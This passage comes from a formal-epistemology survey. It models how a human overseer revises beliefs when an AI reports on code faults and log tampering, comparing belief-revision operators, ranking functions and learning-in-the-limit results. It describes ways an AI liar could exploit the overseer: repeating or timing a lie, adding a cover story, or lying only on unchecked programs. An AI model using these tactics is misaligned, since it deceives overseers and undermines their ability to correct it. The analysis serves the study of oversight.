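The overseer therefore either accepts a report or keeps her beliefs as they were, and her beliefs are always consistent, as *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) sets out. If she would accept φ, she would also accept anything that follows from it. Ordinary AGM revision is the special case in which every world is credible, as *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) proves for a more general version. Rodenhäuser shows that some such compromise is unavoidable. No dynamic attitude can guarantee both that the overseer believes the report and that her beliefs stay consistent, because she may already have ruled the report out.

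The reviewer could count her most plausible worlds as credible, down to some cut-off, but no cut-off lets her refuse the lie ¬f and accept the true report l, which would expose the lie. This is because she finds a mistake of her own about the fault more plausible than tampering. If only her top world is credible, she refuses both. If the top two are credible, she accepts the lie and refuses the report. If the top three are credible, she accepts both. She could instead count only the two worlds with a fault as credible, but then nobody could ever convince her that the code is sound.

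The cut-off after three worlds helps the overseer by excluding (¬f, l). She refuses the elaborate lie, and (f, l) is the only credible world in which the log was altered. As long as the set of credible worlds stays the same, accepting l always makes her believe again that the code is faulty, whatever lies she has accepted before. But if the code were sound and the log altered, she could never come to believe both.

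Several refinements avoid the all-or-nothing choice. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a lower level of credibility, at which the listener gives up ¬φ without accepting φ. This would leave the reviewer undecided about the fault, much as semi-trust does. Aravanis (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, has the listener replace a compound report with a weaker statement that is credible, in the strictest version the most informative one available. (These operators are for news that the world has changed, whereas the reviewer's code stays as it is.)

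In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) allow a listener to reject a claim at first but accept it when given an explanation. Their example is "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today", which becomes believable once she hears that the king visited a local school. They give each world a lower and an upper rank, and the lower may exceed the upper. When the listener hears φ, she keeps the φ-worlds whose lower rank is less than or equal to the upper rank of every φ-world. If there are none, she ignores the report.

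This flexibility can help a liar who has a cover story. Suppose the reviewer's lower and upper ranks are as follows.

| World | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| (f, ¬l) | 0 | 1 |
| (f, l) | 2 | 2 |
| (¬f, l) | 3 | 3 |
| (¬f, ¬l) | 4 | 1 |

She believes in the fault and trusts the log, as before. She ignores "there is no fault", because the lowest upper rank among the worlds without a fault is 1 and both their lower ranks exceed it. If she hears l, she accepts it and keeps her belief in the fault. So far this is what she needs. But she accepts the lie if it comes with an extra detail, as in "There is no fault, although someone did alter the log", because (¬f, l) passes the test on its own.

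These rules all guarantee that beliefs are consistent, but not that they are true. A reviewer who judges a report by its content alone refuses surprising truths for the same reason she refuses lies, as the sceptical listener did. If she accepts everything, the latest report can override all her earlier evidence, as van Benthem and Smets complained about the Success postulate. Hedging seems better when she can name what might be wrong with the source, because she can then use the report as long as the condition holds. When she can't, semi-trust has an advantage over refusal because it leaves her undecided, so even weak evidence from someone else can settle the question.

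### Revising trust after a lie

A detected lie should change how the overseer treats the source's next report. In Rodenhäuser's models of communication, each listener's attitude to each speaker stays fixed. He calls this unrealistic and leaves the question of how trust changes to future work.

His *mixtures* partly solve this problem. A mixture applies one attitude if the listener's current beliefs meet some condition and another if they don't. For example, someone might trust his own eyes unless he believes that he is drunk. Similarly, the reviewer might trust the AI strongly until she believes that someone altered the log, and ignore it from then on. But suppose the AI has already lied to her that there is no fault. When she learns of the tampering, she moves to (¬f, l) and ignores any later lies, but she still believes the first one.

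The hedged upgrade does both. Suppose that she has hedged the lie and a colleague then shows her the fault. A radical upgrade with f gives

(f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l)

If the AI repeats that there is no fault and she hedges again, only (f, ¬l) moves, dropping to the bottom of her ranking. The actual world stays on top, so she still believes there is a fault. Without the hedge, she would believe the AI again, as van Ditmarsch's listeners did. Her ranking includes the source's reliability as one more fact, so ordinary belief revision also revises her trust.

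Trust-sensitive revision with the cells above is weaker here, because those cells let the AI vouch for the log. If the AI says "nobody altered the log" after the colleague's correction, the overseer accepts this in full and returns to her original ranking. When it then says "there is no fault", she believes that too. Under the hedge, the AI's assurance becomes "if the log is intact, the log is intact", which changes nothing. No division into cells reproduces the hedge exactly. Worlds in the same cell are interchangeable, but the hedge adds only worlds with an altered log to a report.

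Groups of overseers face the same problem when they decide whose opinion counts. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* (Gierasimczuk and Skafte) describes three agents who all initially rank the wrong world as most plausible. Only one receives the decisive evidence, so a majority vote permanently keeps the wrong answer. The paper proposes a priority merge, which gives less weight to the agents more responsible for errors. This gives the right answer in its example with two agents, but swapping the two agents reverses the result. The group therefore needs to know who is error-prone before it merges its opinions.

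None of these systems lowers trust in the source more for a lie than for an honest error with the same content, although a lie surely gives more reason to doubt what the source says next. In these systems, trust also depends on what the listener has been able to check. If the AI reports truthfully on every program that the reliable colleague will examine and lies about the others, a listener who follows Singleton and Booth never finds a reason to doubt the AI's expertise.

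## Repeating the same lie

An AI that has told the reviewer the code has no faults can easily repeat the lie nine more times. What it gains by doing so depends on whether her beliefs reflect how many times she has heard it.

### A second telling in an ordinal model

Immediately repeating a factual lie changes nothing under either soft upgrade. After a radical upgrade with ¬f, every ¬f-world already ranks above every f-world, and after a conservative upgrade, the best ¬f-world already ranks first. Repeating a Moorean lie also changes nothing. Once the reviewer has accepted "the code has no fault, and you don't believe that", the statement is false in all her worlds, so there is no world for a second upgrade to promote.

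Repeating a lie can matter if the overseer hears something else in between. Suppose the AI says ¬f, a colleague truthfully reports l, and the AI says ¬f again.

| Report | Radical reviewer | Conservative reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ¬f | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) |
| l | (¬f, l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) | (f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) |
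| ¬f | (¬f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) |

The conservative reviewer had recovered the whole truth after the colleague's report. The repeated lie returns her to believing (¬f, ¬l), so she is also wrong again about the log, which the AI never mentioned. The damage comes from the lie's timing, since she would have ended with the same ranking if the AI had kept quiet at first and lied only after the news of tampering. If the AI and the colleague keep taking turns, her beliefs will alternate between entirely true after he speaks and entirely false after the AI does.

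The radical reviewer ends up believing ¬f and l, as she did before the repeat. But the repeat restores some of the strength that her false belief in ¬f had lost. Suppose she next learns that if someone altered the log, there is a fault. This is true, and it rules out only (¬f, l). If she had learned it before the repeat, she would have come to believe (f, l), the actual world. Now she comes to believe (¬f, ¬l) instead, and is wrong about both the code and the log.

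Liberatore proves that a radical upgrade with φ becomes redundant once the listener makes another radical upgrade with φ or with ¬φ. Ten tellings of the same lie over a long conversation therefore leave the same ranking as if only the last telling had occurred, and nobody can tell from the ranking how many there were. This rule does not hold in general for conservative upgrades, although the first telling is redundant in the example above.

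### Ranks that keep count

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, from 1988, can count repetitions because they assign numbers to worlds instead of only ordering them. Each world's rank is a whole number, 0 or higher, that gives its degree of disbelief, and at least one world has rank 0. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. The reviewer believes φ if ¬φ has a rank above 0, and the rank of ¬φ is the strength of her belief.

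Let her ranks be 0 for (f, ¬l), 2 for (¬f, ¬l), 3 for (f, l) and 5 for (¬f, l). These give the same order as before, and she believes f with strength 2. In *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026) study a family of rules for reports that add a fixed number x to the rank of every world where the report is false. If no world is left at 0, she subtracts the lowest rank from all the ranks. With x = 1, each lie changes the difference between the lowest rank of an f-world and the lowest rank of a ¬f-world by one.

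| Lies heard | (f, ¬l) | (¬f, ¬l) | (f, l) | (¬f, l) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | fault, strength 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | fault, strength 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | undecided |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | no fault, strength 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | no fault, strength 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 3 | no fault, strength 8 |

After three lies the reviewer holds the false belief, and after ten she holds it with strength 8. If a colleague then reports the fault and she gives his reports the same weight as the lies, eight corrections only bring her back to indecision, and the ninth restores her belief in f. In an ordinal model, one correction would restore that belief under either soft upgrade.

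From the sixth lie onwards, her worlds are in the same order that a single radical upgrade would have produced, and further lies increase the numbers without changing that order. So in this model, a radical upgrade is roughly the result of hearing the same thing many times.

The value of x can represent how much the reviewer trusts a source. If she shifts by 3 for her colleague and by 1 for the AI, three corrections from the colleague undo ten lies from the AI. If she had also shifted by 3 for the AI, one lie would have been enough to make her believe ¬f.

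### Rules under which repetition levels off

Repetition can have no effect even when beliefs have numerical strengths. Under Spohn's own rule, conditionalization, a report comes with the strength that the belief should have afterwards, so hearing it again at the same strength changes nothing. Schwind and colleagues compare the two kinds of rule and find that repetition adds up under theirs but not under conditionalization. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008) also point out in *Improvement Operators* that it is unclear where this strength comes from when the listener hears only the bare statement.

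Their own proposal needs no numbers as input. An *improvement operator* drops the Success postulate and requires only that the listener believe φ after hearing it some finite number of times. Each report moves the φ-worlds up one level relative to the others. The postulates are so strict that the old order and the report together determine the new order. For the reviewer and the lie ¬f, this gives:

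| Lies heard | Ranking | Verdict | Verdict given l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) | fault | fault |
| 1 | (f, ¬l) ≈ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≈ (¬f, l) | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≈ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, l) | no fault | no fault |
| 3 or more | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) | no fault | no fault |

Repeating the lie keeps changing the reviewer's plausibility order even after she believes it. The third telling changes no verdict, but it puts every ¬f-world above every f-world, after which the order stops changing. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that enough repetitions always produce the same order as a radical upgrade, and that further repetitions leave it unchanged. If the reviewer takes later true reports as radical upgrades, the third lie increases the number of possible sets of true reports relative to which ¬f is entrenched from 20 to 28,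 out of 256.

The levelling off also limits what the AI can gain. From the bottom row, three corrections of the same kind bring her back to f, whether she has heard three lies or a thousand. With ranks and x = 1, a thousand lies would take 999 corrections.

(Improvement operators have another advantage over the soft upgrades, which is that they can create ties. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that a suitable series of reports can turn any ranking into any other. A reviewer who uses one can always return to having no opinion.)

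Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, compares six rules for changing ranks, five of them from van Ditmarsch (2005), to see which best fits the AGM postulates. We can also compare how each rule changes the ranks when a lie is repeated. The table starts from the reviewer's original ranks and applies one rule throughout, to both the lies and the corrections.

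| What the rule does to worlds where the report is false | Strength of ¬f after one lie | After ten lies | Corrections then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 1 | none, she still believes f | 8 | 9 |
| deletes them | certainty | certainty | no number is enough |
| raises those at rank 0 to rank 1 | none, she still believes f | 1 | 2 |
| puts them all one rank below the worst world where it is true | 4 | 4 | 1 |
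| shifts them together so that the best has rank 1, and the others so that their best has rank 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| adds enough to put them all below the others, keeping their order | 4 | 40 | 1 |

The rule in the last row, which Camargo recommends, is a numerical version of radical upgrade. After ten lies it leaves ¬f stronger than any other rule except deletion does, but one correction is enough to remove the belief because each new report outranks everything before it. A belief's strength alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to remove. Repeating a lie makes it harder to correct only if the overseer also revises beliefs in small steps when receiving corrections.

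The rule in the fifth row is conditionalization with a fixed target strength of 1. Under this rule, a reviewer who believes f with strength 2 and hears a colleague confirm it would drop to strength 1, which is why Camargo rejects the rule. The rule in the fourth row has a worse side effect. A lie and its correction together erase every difference in plausibility between worlds that agree about the fault, so the reviewer regains her belief in f but loses her opinion of the log.

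### Ten reports or one report ten times

Adding the same amount for each report corresponds, in probability theory, to dividing the odds by the same factor. Suppose the AI says "no fault" about 80% of sound programs and 20% of faulty ones, so its report is four times as likely if the code is sound, and the reviewer starts with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a fault. By Bayes' rule, each independent report divides those odds by four. After three reports the odds are 4 to 1 against a fault, and after ten they are 65,536 to 1 against. The base-4 logarithms of the odds in favour of a fault are 2 at the start, −1 after three reports and −8 after ten, the same figures as with ranks.

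But Bayes' rule allows her to multiply the ratios only if the reports are independent given the state of the code, meaning that once we know whether there is a fault, one report does not change the probability of the next. Repeated reports are not independent in this way. If the AI has said "no fault" once and is simply repeating itself, the second report was bound to come whether the code is sound or faulty, so its ratio is 1 and it should not change her odds. After ten tellings her odds should still be 4 to 1 in favour of a fault, so she should never have changed her mind.

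Real repeats may lie somewhere in between. Suppose that before each new statement there is an even chance that the AI runs fresh tests, with the same error rates, and otherwise it repeats its last verdict. A second "no fault" then has a probability of 90% if the code is sound and 60% if it is faulty. The ratio is 1.5 instead of 4, and the reviewer needs five reports to start favouring ¬f where three independent ones would have been enough. (The tests do have to be fresh. Running the same deterministic tests again on the same code is only a slower way of repeating the verdict.)

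So the rule that adds 1 each time is right for ten independent checks, but not for one check that the AI mentions ten times. An overseer who treats each mention as a new check lets the AI entrench a lie by repeating it.

The main positive result about counting rules depends on this condition. Schwind and colleagues consider an endless series of random reports, some of them false, and make two assumptions:

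- *Reliability*: at every step, the report is more likely to be true in the actual world than in any other given world, by at least some fixed margin ε.
- *Independence*: whether a report is true in one world has no bearing on whether it is true in another, or on any other report.

They prove that a listener who adds x each time will then rank the actual world alone at the top with a probability that approaches 1. The proof considers the gap between the rank of any wrong world and that of the actual world. Each report changes the gap by x, −x or 0, and on average the gap grows by at least xε, so over many independent reports it becomes increasingly likely to have grown. With x = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the chance that the gap has grown by no more than 10 is at most 61% after 100 reports, 11% after 200 and 0.03% after 500. These bounds are cautious. In simulations with 64 worlds and 1,000 series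 of reports per setting, a margin of 0.2 always led to the truth in under 50 steps on average.

If the source instead draws one report at random, by the same procedure, and repeats it forever, the reports are no longer independent, but each is exactly as reliable as before. The gap after n steps is then n times the first change. If the first report was false in the actual world and true in some other world, the actual world falls further behind that other world with every repeat and never recovers. None of a deliberate liar's reports about the fault is true in the actual world, so the liar also breaks the reliability condition, and the theorem does not protect the reviewer against it.

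One remedy is to count sources instead of reports, so that each source can change the overseer's beliefs only once per question. This requires a record of who said what, which a plausibility ranking doesn't contain. It also fails if the sources share a weakness, for example if five colleagues have all read the same altered log.

The hedge from the previous section deals with both difficulties, provided that she has thought of the weakness. If she takes each "no fault" as "if the log is intact, there is no fault", every telling adds 1 to (f, ¬l) and to no other world. Ten tellings give

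| (f, ¬l) | (¬f, ¬l) | (f, l) | (¬f, l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

For the moment she believes that there is no fault. But the rank of (f, l) is still 2 below that of (¬f, l), as it was at the start, so when she learns of the tampering she believes in the fault again. This holds however many times the AI repeats the lie. Without the hedge, hearing it ten times would have left her believing ¬f given l with strength 8. The same hedge works for the five colleagues, because all their reports depend on one log.

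### Stubborn, overconfident and hasty listeners

Repetition also matters if the listener ignores a report until she has heard it often enough. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) model confirmation bias this way in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*. It is one of three biases that they add to deletion (which they call conditioning), the radical upgrade and the conservative upgrade. They then ask whether the biased listener can still find the actual world from a stream that contains every true observation and no false ones.

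A *stubbornness function* D assigns a whole number to each proposition. The listener revises by an observation only once she has received it as many times as D assigns to its negation. An unbiased listener has the value 1 everywhere. (Read literally, their formula counts only earlier occurrences, so even an unbiased listener would ignore everything the first time. Their explanation makes clear that the current one should count.)

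If the reviewer's stubbornness about f is 3, the first two lies leave her beliefs unchanged, and the third has the full effect of an upgrade. This resembles the ranking function with strength 2, but further lies don't strengthen her false belief, and if her stubbornness about ¬f is 1, a single correction restores her belief in f. However, her resistance to the lie never recovers. The formula doesn't reset the count, so when the AI repeats the lie after the correction, she believes it at once.

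Stubbornness also delays the acceptance of truths, and can prevent learning altogether. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk show this with four worlds that match the reviewer's: two facts, each of which she can observe to be true or false. If every proposition has a stubbornness of 2 and she observes each truth exactly once, she never revises her beliefs. She can learn if the stream repeats every truth endlessly. With this listener, an honest source that says things only once is therefore at a disadvantage against a liar that repeats itself.

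The second bias is *framing*, in which the listener replaces what she observes with something else. In the main version the replacement is more specific than the observation, which models overconfidence. For example, the reviewer might hear "someone altered the log" and take in "someone altered the log, although there is no fault", turning a truth into a falsehood. If her framing is static, she always reads the same observation the same way, so repeating the truth repeats the mistake. If her framing can vary, and she misreads only finitely many observations before a full and accurate stream begins, she still reaches the truth by radical upgrade.

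Their *anchoring* bias describes a hasty listener. She revises conservatively, and if several worlds then tie for most plausible, she picks one at random and acts as though it were the best. With deletion, she discards all the others, so she finds the actual world early if she picked it and otherwise loses it for good. Anchoring usually means sticking to a first impression, but here it means relying on the latest information.

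Papadamos and Gierasimczuk tested all this on random problems, in series of 200. Each problem had about 5 worlds and 12 possible observations, and the stream ran two to four items longer than the number of observations. Without any bias, the three methods identified the actual world this often:

| Method | Success without bias |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 94–98% |
| Radical upgrade | 97–99% |
| Conservative upgrade | 77–82% |

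The first two can in theory learn anything that any method can learn. They fell short of 100% because some of the random problems had no solution.

The biased versions did worse, except for the conservative upgrade, which improved when anchoring made it choose between ties. Framing hurt deletion especially, since a single misreading can delete the actual world. The anchored methods also beat the unbiased ones when resources were short. In that experiment, a listener began with a budget of at most 100, halved it at each revision and stopped once it fell below 1, so she could revise at most seven times. Anchoring presumably helped because a guess is better than an unresolved tie when no more evidence is coming.

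We can learn little about lies from these figures, because every observation in the streams was true. The simulations never tested a stubborn listener on a repeated falsehood, where stubbornness might have helped her. The design also partly explains why confirmation bias performed poorly. Stubbornness ranged from 1 to 5, but in a stream of about 15 items at most three observations can occur five times.

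In later work, Baccini, Gierasimczuk and two colleagues (2025) examined why the conservative upgrade does so much worse, and found that the starting order matters a great deal. The conservative upgrade succeeds on every problem where each world has a finite set of observations that singles it out, provided that the listener starts with all worlds tied. The reviewer's problem meets the first condition, but she doesn't start with ties. If the code were sound and the log altered, alternating true reports of ¬f and l would move her back and forth between (¬f, ¬l) and (f, l) under her usual ranking, however often she heard them. If she started with all worlds tied, she would need to hear each report only once to settle on the true world, (¬f, l).

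*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) assigns a cost to changing one's mind. In its simulations, confirmation bias and polarised attitudes emerge from how conservative the agents are and how heavily they weigh the evidence, with no threshold on repeats. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a probabilistic model with two states and two signals, in which less trust in the source changes the size of a listener's bias but never its form. *DERELAB* (2026) measures confirmation bias and anchoring (in the usual sense of keeping one's first conclusion) in language models over successive updates. Schwind and colleagues come closest to the repeated lie because their streams contain false reports, but they too assume that no report copies another.

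## Corrections, uncorrected errors and endless error

The reviewer may work with the same AI for years and hear thousands of reports, some of them false and some later withdrawn. The immediate effect of one lie then matters less than whether her way of revising beliefs eventually leads her to the truth. Formal learning theory, which goes back to work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, studies such questions.

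### Finding the truth in the limit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) opens with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist concludes that they are after seeing the first black one, and changes her mind if she ever sees a white one. She ends up with the right answer whatever the ravens are like, but she can't tell when she has reached it, because a white raven might still turn up. A sceptical ornithologist believes only what her observations imply, so she is never wrong, but she never answers the question if all ravens are black.

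Gold called this kind of success identification in the limit. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) applies it to revisers with plausibility rankings. A problem consists of a set of worlds and a set of observations the learner could receive, both finite or countably infinite, such that no two worlds make exactly the same observations true. A data stream is an endless sequence of these observations. It is *sound* for a world if every observation in it is true there, and *complete* if every observation that is true there appears at least once. A method identifies a world in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, it is the learner's only most plausible world from some point on. The method solves the problem if it does this for every world in the set.

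Suppose the reviewer can hear f ("there is a fault"), l ("someone altered the log") and their negations. The actual world is (f, l), so a sound and complete stream contains f and l at least once each, and nothing false. Deletion and radical upgrades both lead her to believe (f, l) as soon as she has heard both reports, whichever of the 75 possible rankings she starts with.

A method is *universal* if, given a suitable starting ranking, it solves every problem that any method can solve. Baltag and colleagues prove that deletion and radical upgrades are both universal on sound and complete streams, but conservative upgrades are not. For example, suppose the reviewer knows that at least one of f and l is true, and can hear f or l when it is true but never a denial of either. To be able to learn (f, ¬l) or (¬f, l), she has to start with both ranked above (f, l), because no report could lift either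 one past it. But if (f, l) is the actual world, a conservative upgrade with f takes her to (f, ¬l), one with l takes her to (¬f, l), and she switches between the two forever. From the same starting ranking, deletion would leave only (f, l) once she had heard both f and l.

### Which starting rankings work

With infinitely many worlds, a good starting ranking can be surprisingly hard to choose. Suppose the reviewer wants to know how many faults the code has and can only hear reports of the form "there are at most k faults". If there are five, she will sooner or later hear "at most five" but never "at most four", so the sensible guess is the lowest bound she has heard so far. A reviser makes that guess only if she ranks larger numbers as more plausible than smaller ones. Her ranking then has no top, since there is always a larger number, so she has no definite guess until the first report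 arrives.

Any ranking with a favourite does worse than this one. If her favourite is three and the truth is five, every true report is consistent with three, so she never gives it up. Baltag and colleagues use a problem with this structure to prove that, if every set of worlds must have a most plausible member, a method that keeps its conjecture whenever new information is consistent with it cannot be universal.

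They build suitable rankings from what Dana Angluin called *tell-tales*. A tell-tale for a world s is a finite set of observations, all true at s, that makes it safe to guess s. If the guess is wrong and the actual world is some other world where those observations are true, then at least one observation true there is false at s, so the learner will eventually find out. For five faults, "at most five" is enough. If there are really four, she will hear "at most four" and correct herself. The ranking puts s above t whenever every observation in the tell-tale for s is also true at t. Baltag and colleagues add some observations to the tell-tales so that this never goes round in a circle. (The printed definition of the ranking has s and t the wrong way round, but the proof uses this version.)

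The difficulty disappears if the reviewer can also hear "there are more than k faults". The observations are then *closed under negation*, meaning that she can hear the denial of any statement she can hear. Any ranking without ties then works, provided each world has only finitely many worlds above it. Each world above the actual one differs from it on some observation. A complete stream eventually includes either that observation or its denial, whichever is true, and the higher world then drops below the actual one or disappears. After finitely many reports, no worlds remain above the actual one.

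### Errors that someone later corrects

Baltag and colleagues then allow false reports, provided that the stream contains only finitely many and that the negation of each one appears later. They called such streams "fair" if they were also complete. Gierasimczuk and Skafte renamed them "self-correcting", because "fair" has other meanings in voting theory. A stream in which the AI says "no fault" a million times, and a colleague then says "there is a fault" once, can be self-correcting. A stream in which the AI tells one lie a year forever is not self-correcting, even if someone corrects each lie within the hour.

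Deletion fails on self-correcting streams that contain errors, because the first false report permanently removes the actual world. Radical upgrades succeed on every complete self-correcting stream if the observations are closed under negation. They eventually bring the reviewer to the actual world and keep her there, from the same starting rankings that work for true reports.

The proof rests on an error-correction lemma. Radical upgrades with p, then with any sequence of reports σ, then with ¬p, leave the same ranking as upgrades with σ followed by ¬p. This is half of Liberatore's redundancy result, which explained why only the last telling of a lie counts. Take any two worlds. After a series of radical upgrades, the higher of the two is the one that satisfies the latest report on which they differ. If they differ on p, the final report ¬p settles their order regardless of the first. If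 they agree on p, the first report never affected their order.

Baltag and colleagues prove it differently, by treating an upgrade as sorting worlds into blocks. A radical upgrade with p makes two blocks, with the p-worlds above the rest. Further upgrades divide these into smaller blocks, and the latest report determines which blocks rank highest. Starting with p could make a difference only by splitting some final block into p-worlds and ¬p-worlds. But the last report has already separated them, so one part of every such split is empty.

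We can check the lemma on the reviewer. The AI says ¬f, a colleague reports l, and the colleague then reports f.

| Report | With the lie | Without the lie |
|---|---|---|
| ¬f | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) | |
| l | (¬f, l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) | (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) |
| f | (f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) | (f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) |

The rankings differ after l but coincide after f. From then on, nothing she hears could reveal that the AI ever lied to her, and the lie cannot affect her beliefs again unless someone repeats it.

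The main result follows. In a self-correcting stream, every false report is eventually followed by its negation. By the lemma, deleting all the false reports therefore makes no difference to her ranking once the last correction has arrived. The remaining stream is sound and complete, and radical upgrades are already known to succeed on such streams.

If every report concerns only one of the two facts, then once the radical reviewer has heard about both, she believes the latest report on the fault and the latest report on the log. She has the whole truth from the point when the latest report on each is true and every later report is true too. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes, and she can't tell when it has happened, because somebody may later correct the report she has just accepted.

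### What a conservative reviewer keeps of a corrected lie

The lemma fails for conservative upgrades. The same three reports give:

| Report | With the lie | Without the lie |
|---|---|---|
| ¬f | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) | |
| l | (f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) | (f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) |
| f | (f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) | (f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) |

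All her beliefs about the facts are true in both columns. But because of the lie, she believes ¬f given ¬l, whereas without it she would believe f given ¬l. The AI can exploit this by now saying "nobody altered the log". The reviewer who heard the first lie then moves to (¬f, ¬l) and again believes that the code is sound, although a colleague has explicitly told her otherwise and the AI has not mentioned the fault again. After the same second lie, a radical reviewer would move to (f, ¬l) and still believe that there is a fault.

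The correction left this trace because she already believed it when it came. News of the tampering had brought her back to f, so her top world already had a fault when the colleague reported it, and a conservative upgrade with something she already believes changes nothing. Baltag and colleagues call this property strong conservatism and blame it for the method's weakness. If the colleague had reported the fault first and the tampering second, the correction would have reversed the lie directly, and no trace would have remained.

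On a longer stream, a corrected lie can also keep a conservative reviewer from ever reaching a verdict. Baccini and colleagues give an example with two facts, p and q, where p is true and q is false. All four worlds start out tied, and the reports are q, ¬p, p, and then ¬q forever. This stream is complete and self-correcting, since p corrects the false ¬p and ¬q corrects the false q. For the reviewer, let p be "there is a fault" and q "the log is intact":

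| Report | Ranking |
|---|---|
| none | (f, ¬l) ≈ (¬f, ¬l) ≈ (f, l) ≈ (¬f, l) |
| ¬l | (f, ¬l) ≈ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≈ (¬f, l) |
| ¬f | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≈ (¬f, l) |
| f | (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≈ (¬f, l) |
| l, and l forever after | (f, l) ≈ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) |

She never makes up her mind about the fault. The first false report left both l-worlds below the most plausible worlds, so the conflicting reports about the fault reordered only worlds with an intact log. When she learned the truth about the log, the two l-worlds became the most plausible, and the earlier reports had not ranked one above the other. A radical reviewer would have applied "there is a fault" to those worlds too, and would have ended with (f, l) as the single most plausible world.

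Starting with a different ranking doesn't help. Baccini and colleagues note that, for this problem, conservative upgrades work only from the ranking with all worlds tied, even when every report is true. That ranking fails on some self-correcting streams, so none of the reviewer's 75 rankings works for every such stream. Her usual ranking would get her to (f, l) on this stream, but it fails on others, such as the one in the previous section where the code was sound and the log altered. Nobody has yet characterised the problems on which conservative upgrades can cope with errors, or the starting rankings that would make this possible.

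The 2019 paper makes conservative upgrades look worse than they are when there are no errors. Baltag and colleagues state that these upgrades fail on some problems whose observations are closed under negation. The claim is correct, as Baccini and colleagues acknowledge, but the four-world example given for it doesn't establish it. The observations in the example amount to f, l and a report that is true everywhere. The learner can never hear ¬f or ¬l, so the observations are not closed under negation. If we add the missing denials, conservative upgrades solve the problem. Baccini and colleagues prove that they solve every problem with finitely many worlds and observations closed under negation, provided that no report is false. Any example that establishes the claim therefore needs infinitely many worlds.

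The philosopher Kevin Kelly had already found a related defect in several strict forms of minimal change, which he named *inductive amnesia*. A method has this defect if it can predict the future only by forgetting the past. Suppose the reviewer follows a nightly test that either passes (P) or fails (F), over three nights. She finds it most plausible that the test always passes (PPP), next that it always fails (FFF), and then PFF, with the other five sequences less plausible. The test passes on the first night, so a conservative reviewer still finds PPP most plausible. When it fails on the second night, she moves to FFF, the most plausible sequence with a failure on that night. She then predicts a failure on the third night, which is reasonable, but she also believes that the test failed on the first night, although she saw it pass.

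If she starts with all eight sequences tied, she remembers both results, but PFP and PFF remain tied and she predicts nothing. A radical reviewer who starts with the first ranking ends with PFF on top, so she remembers both results and predicts the third. This also explains why conservative upgrades can be enough when there are finitely many worlds. A reviewer who starts with ties can wait until the reports have ruled out every world but one. With infinitely many worlds, the reports may never do that, and she has to commit before the evidence is complete, as the bold ornithologist did.

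The table gives the record of all three operations on complete streams.

| Reports | Deletion | Radical upgrade | Conservative upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true, some denials unavailable | solves every solvable problem | solves every solvable problem | fails on some problems with three worlds |
| All true, closed under negation, finitely many worlds | solves all of them | solves all of them | solves all of them if every world starts tied |
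| All true, closed under negation, infinitely many worlds | solves all of them | solves all of them | fails on some |
| Self-correcting, closed under negation | fails after the first false report | solves all of them | fails on some problems with four worlds |

Baccini and colleagues add that, when all reports are true, a starting ranking works for deletion exactly when it works for radical upgrades. If observations are closed under negation, the same rankings also work for radical upgrades when errors occur, so an overseer who uses radical upgrades does not need a different starting ranking for an AI that may lie. All these results concern reports about plain facts. Streams of statements about the overseer's own beliefs behave differently, even when every statement is true.

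### Lies that nobody contradicts

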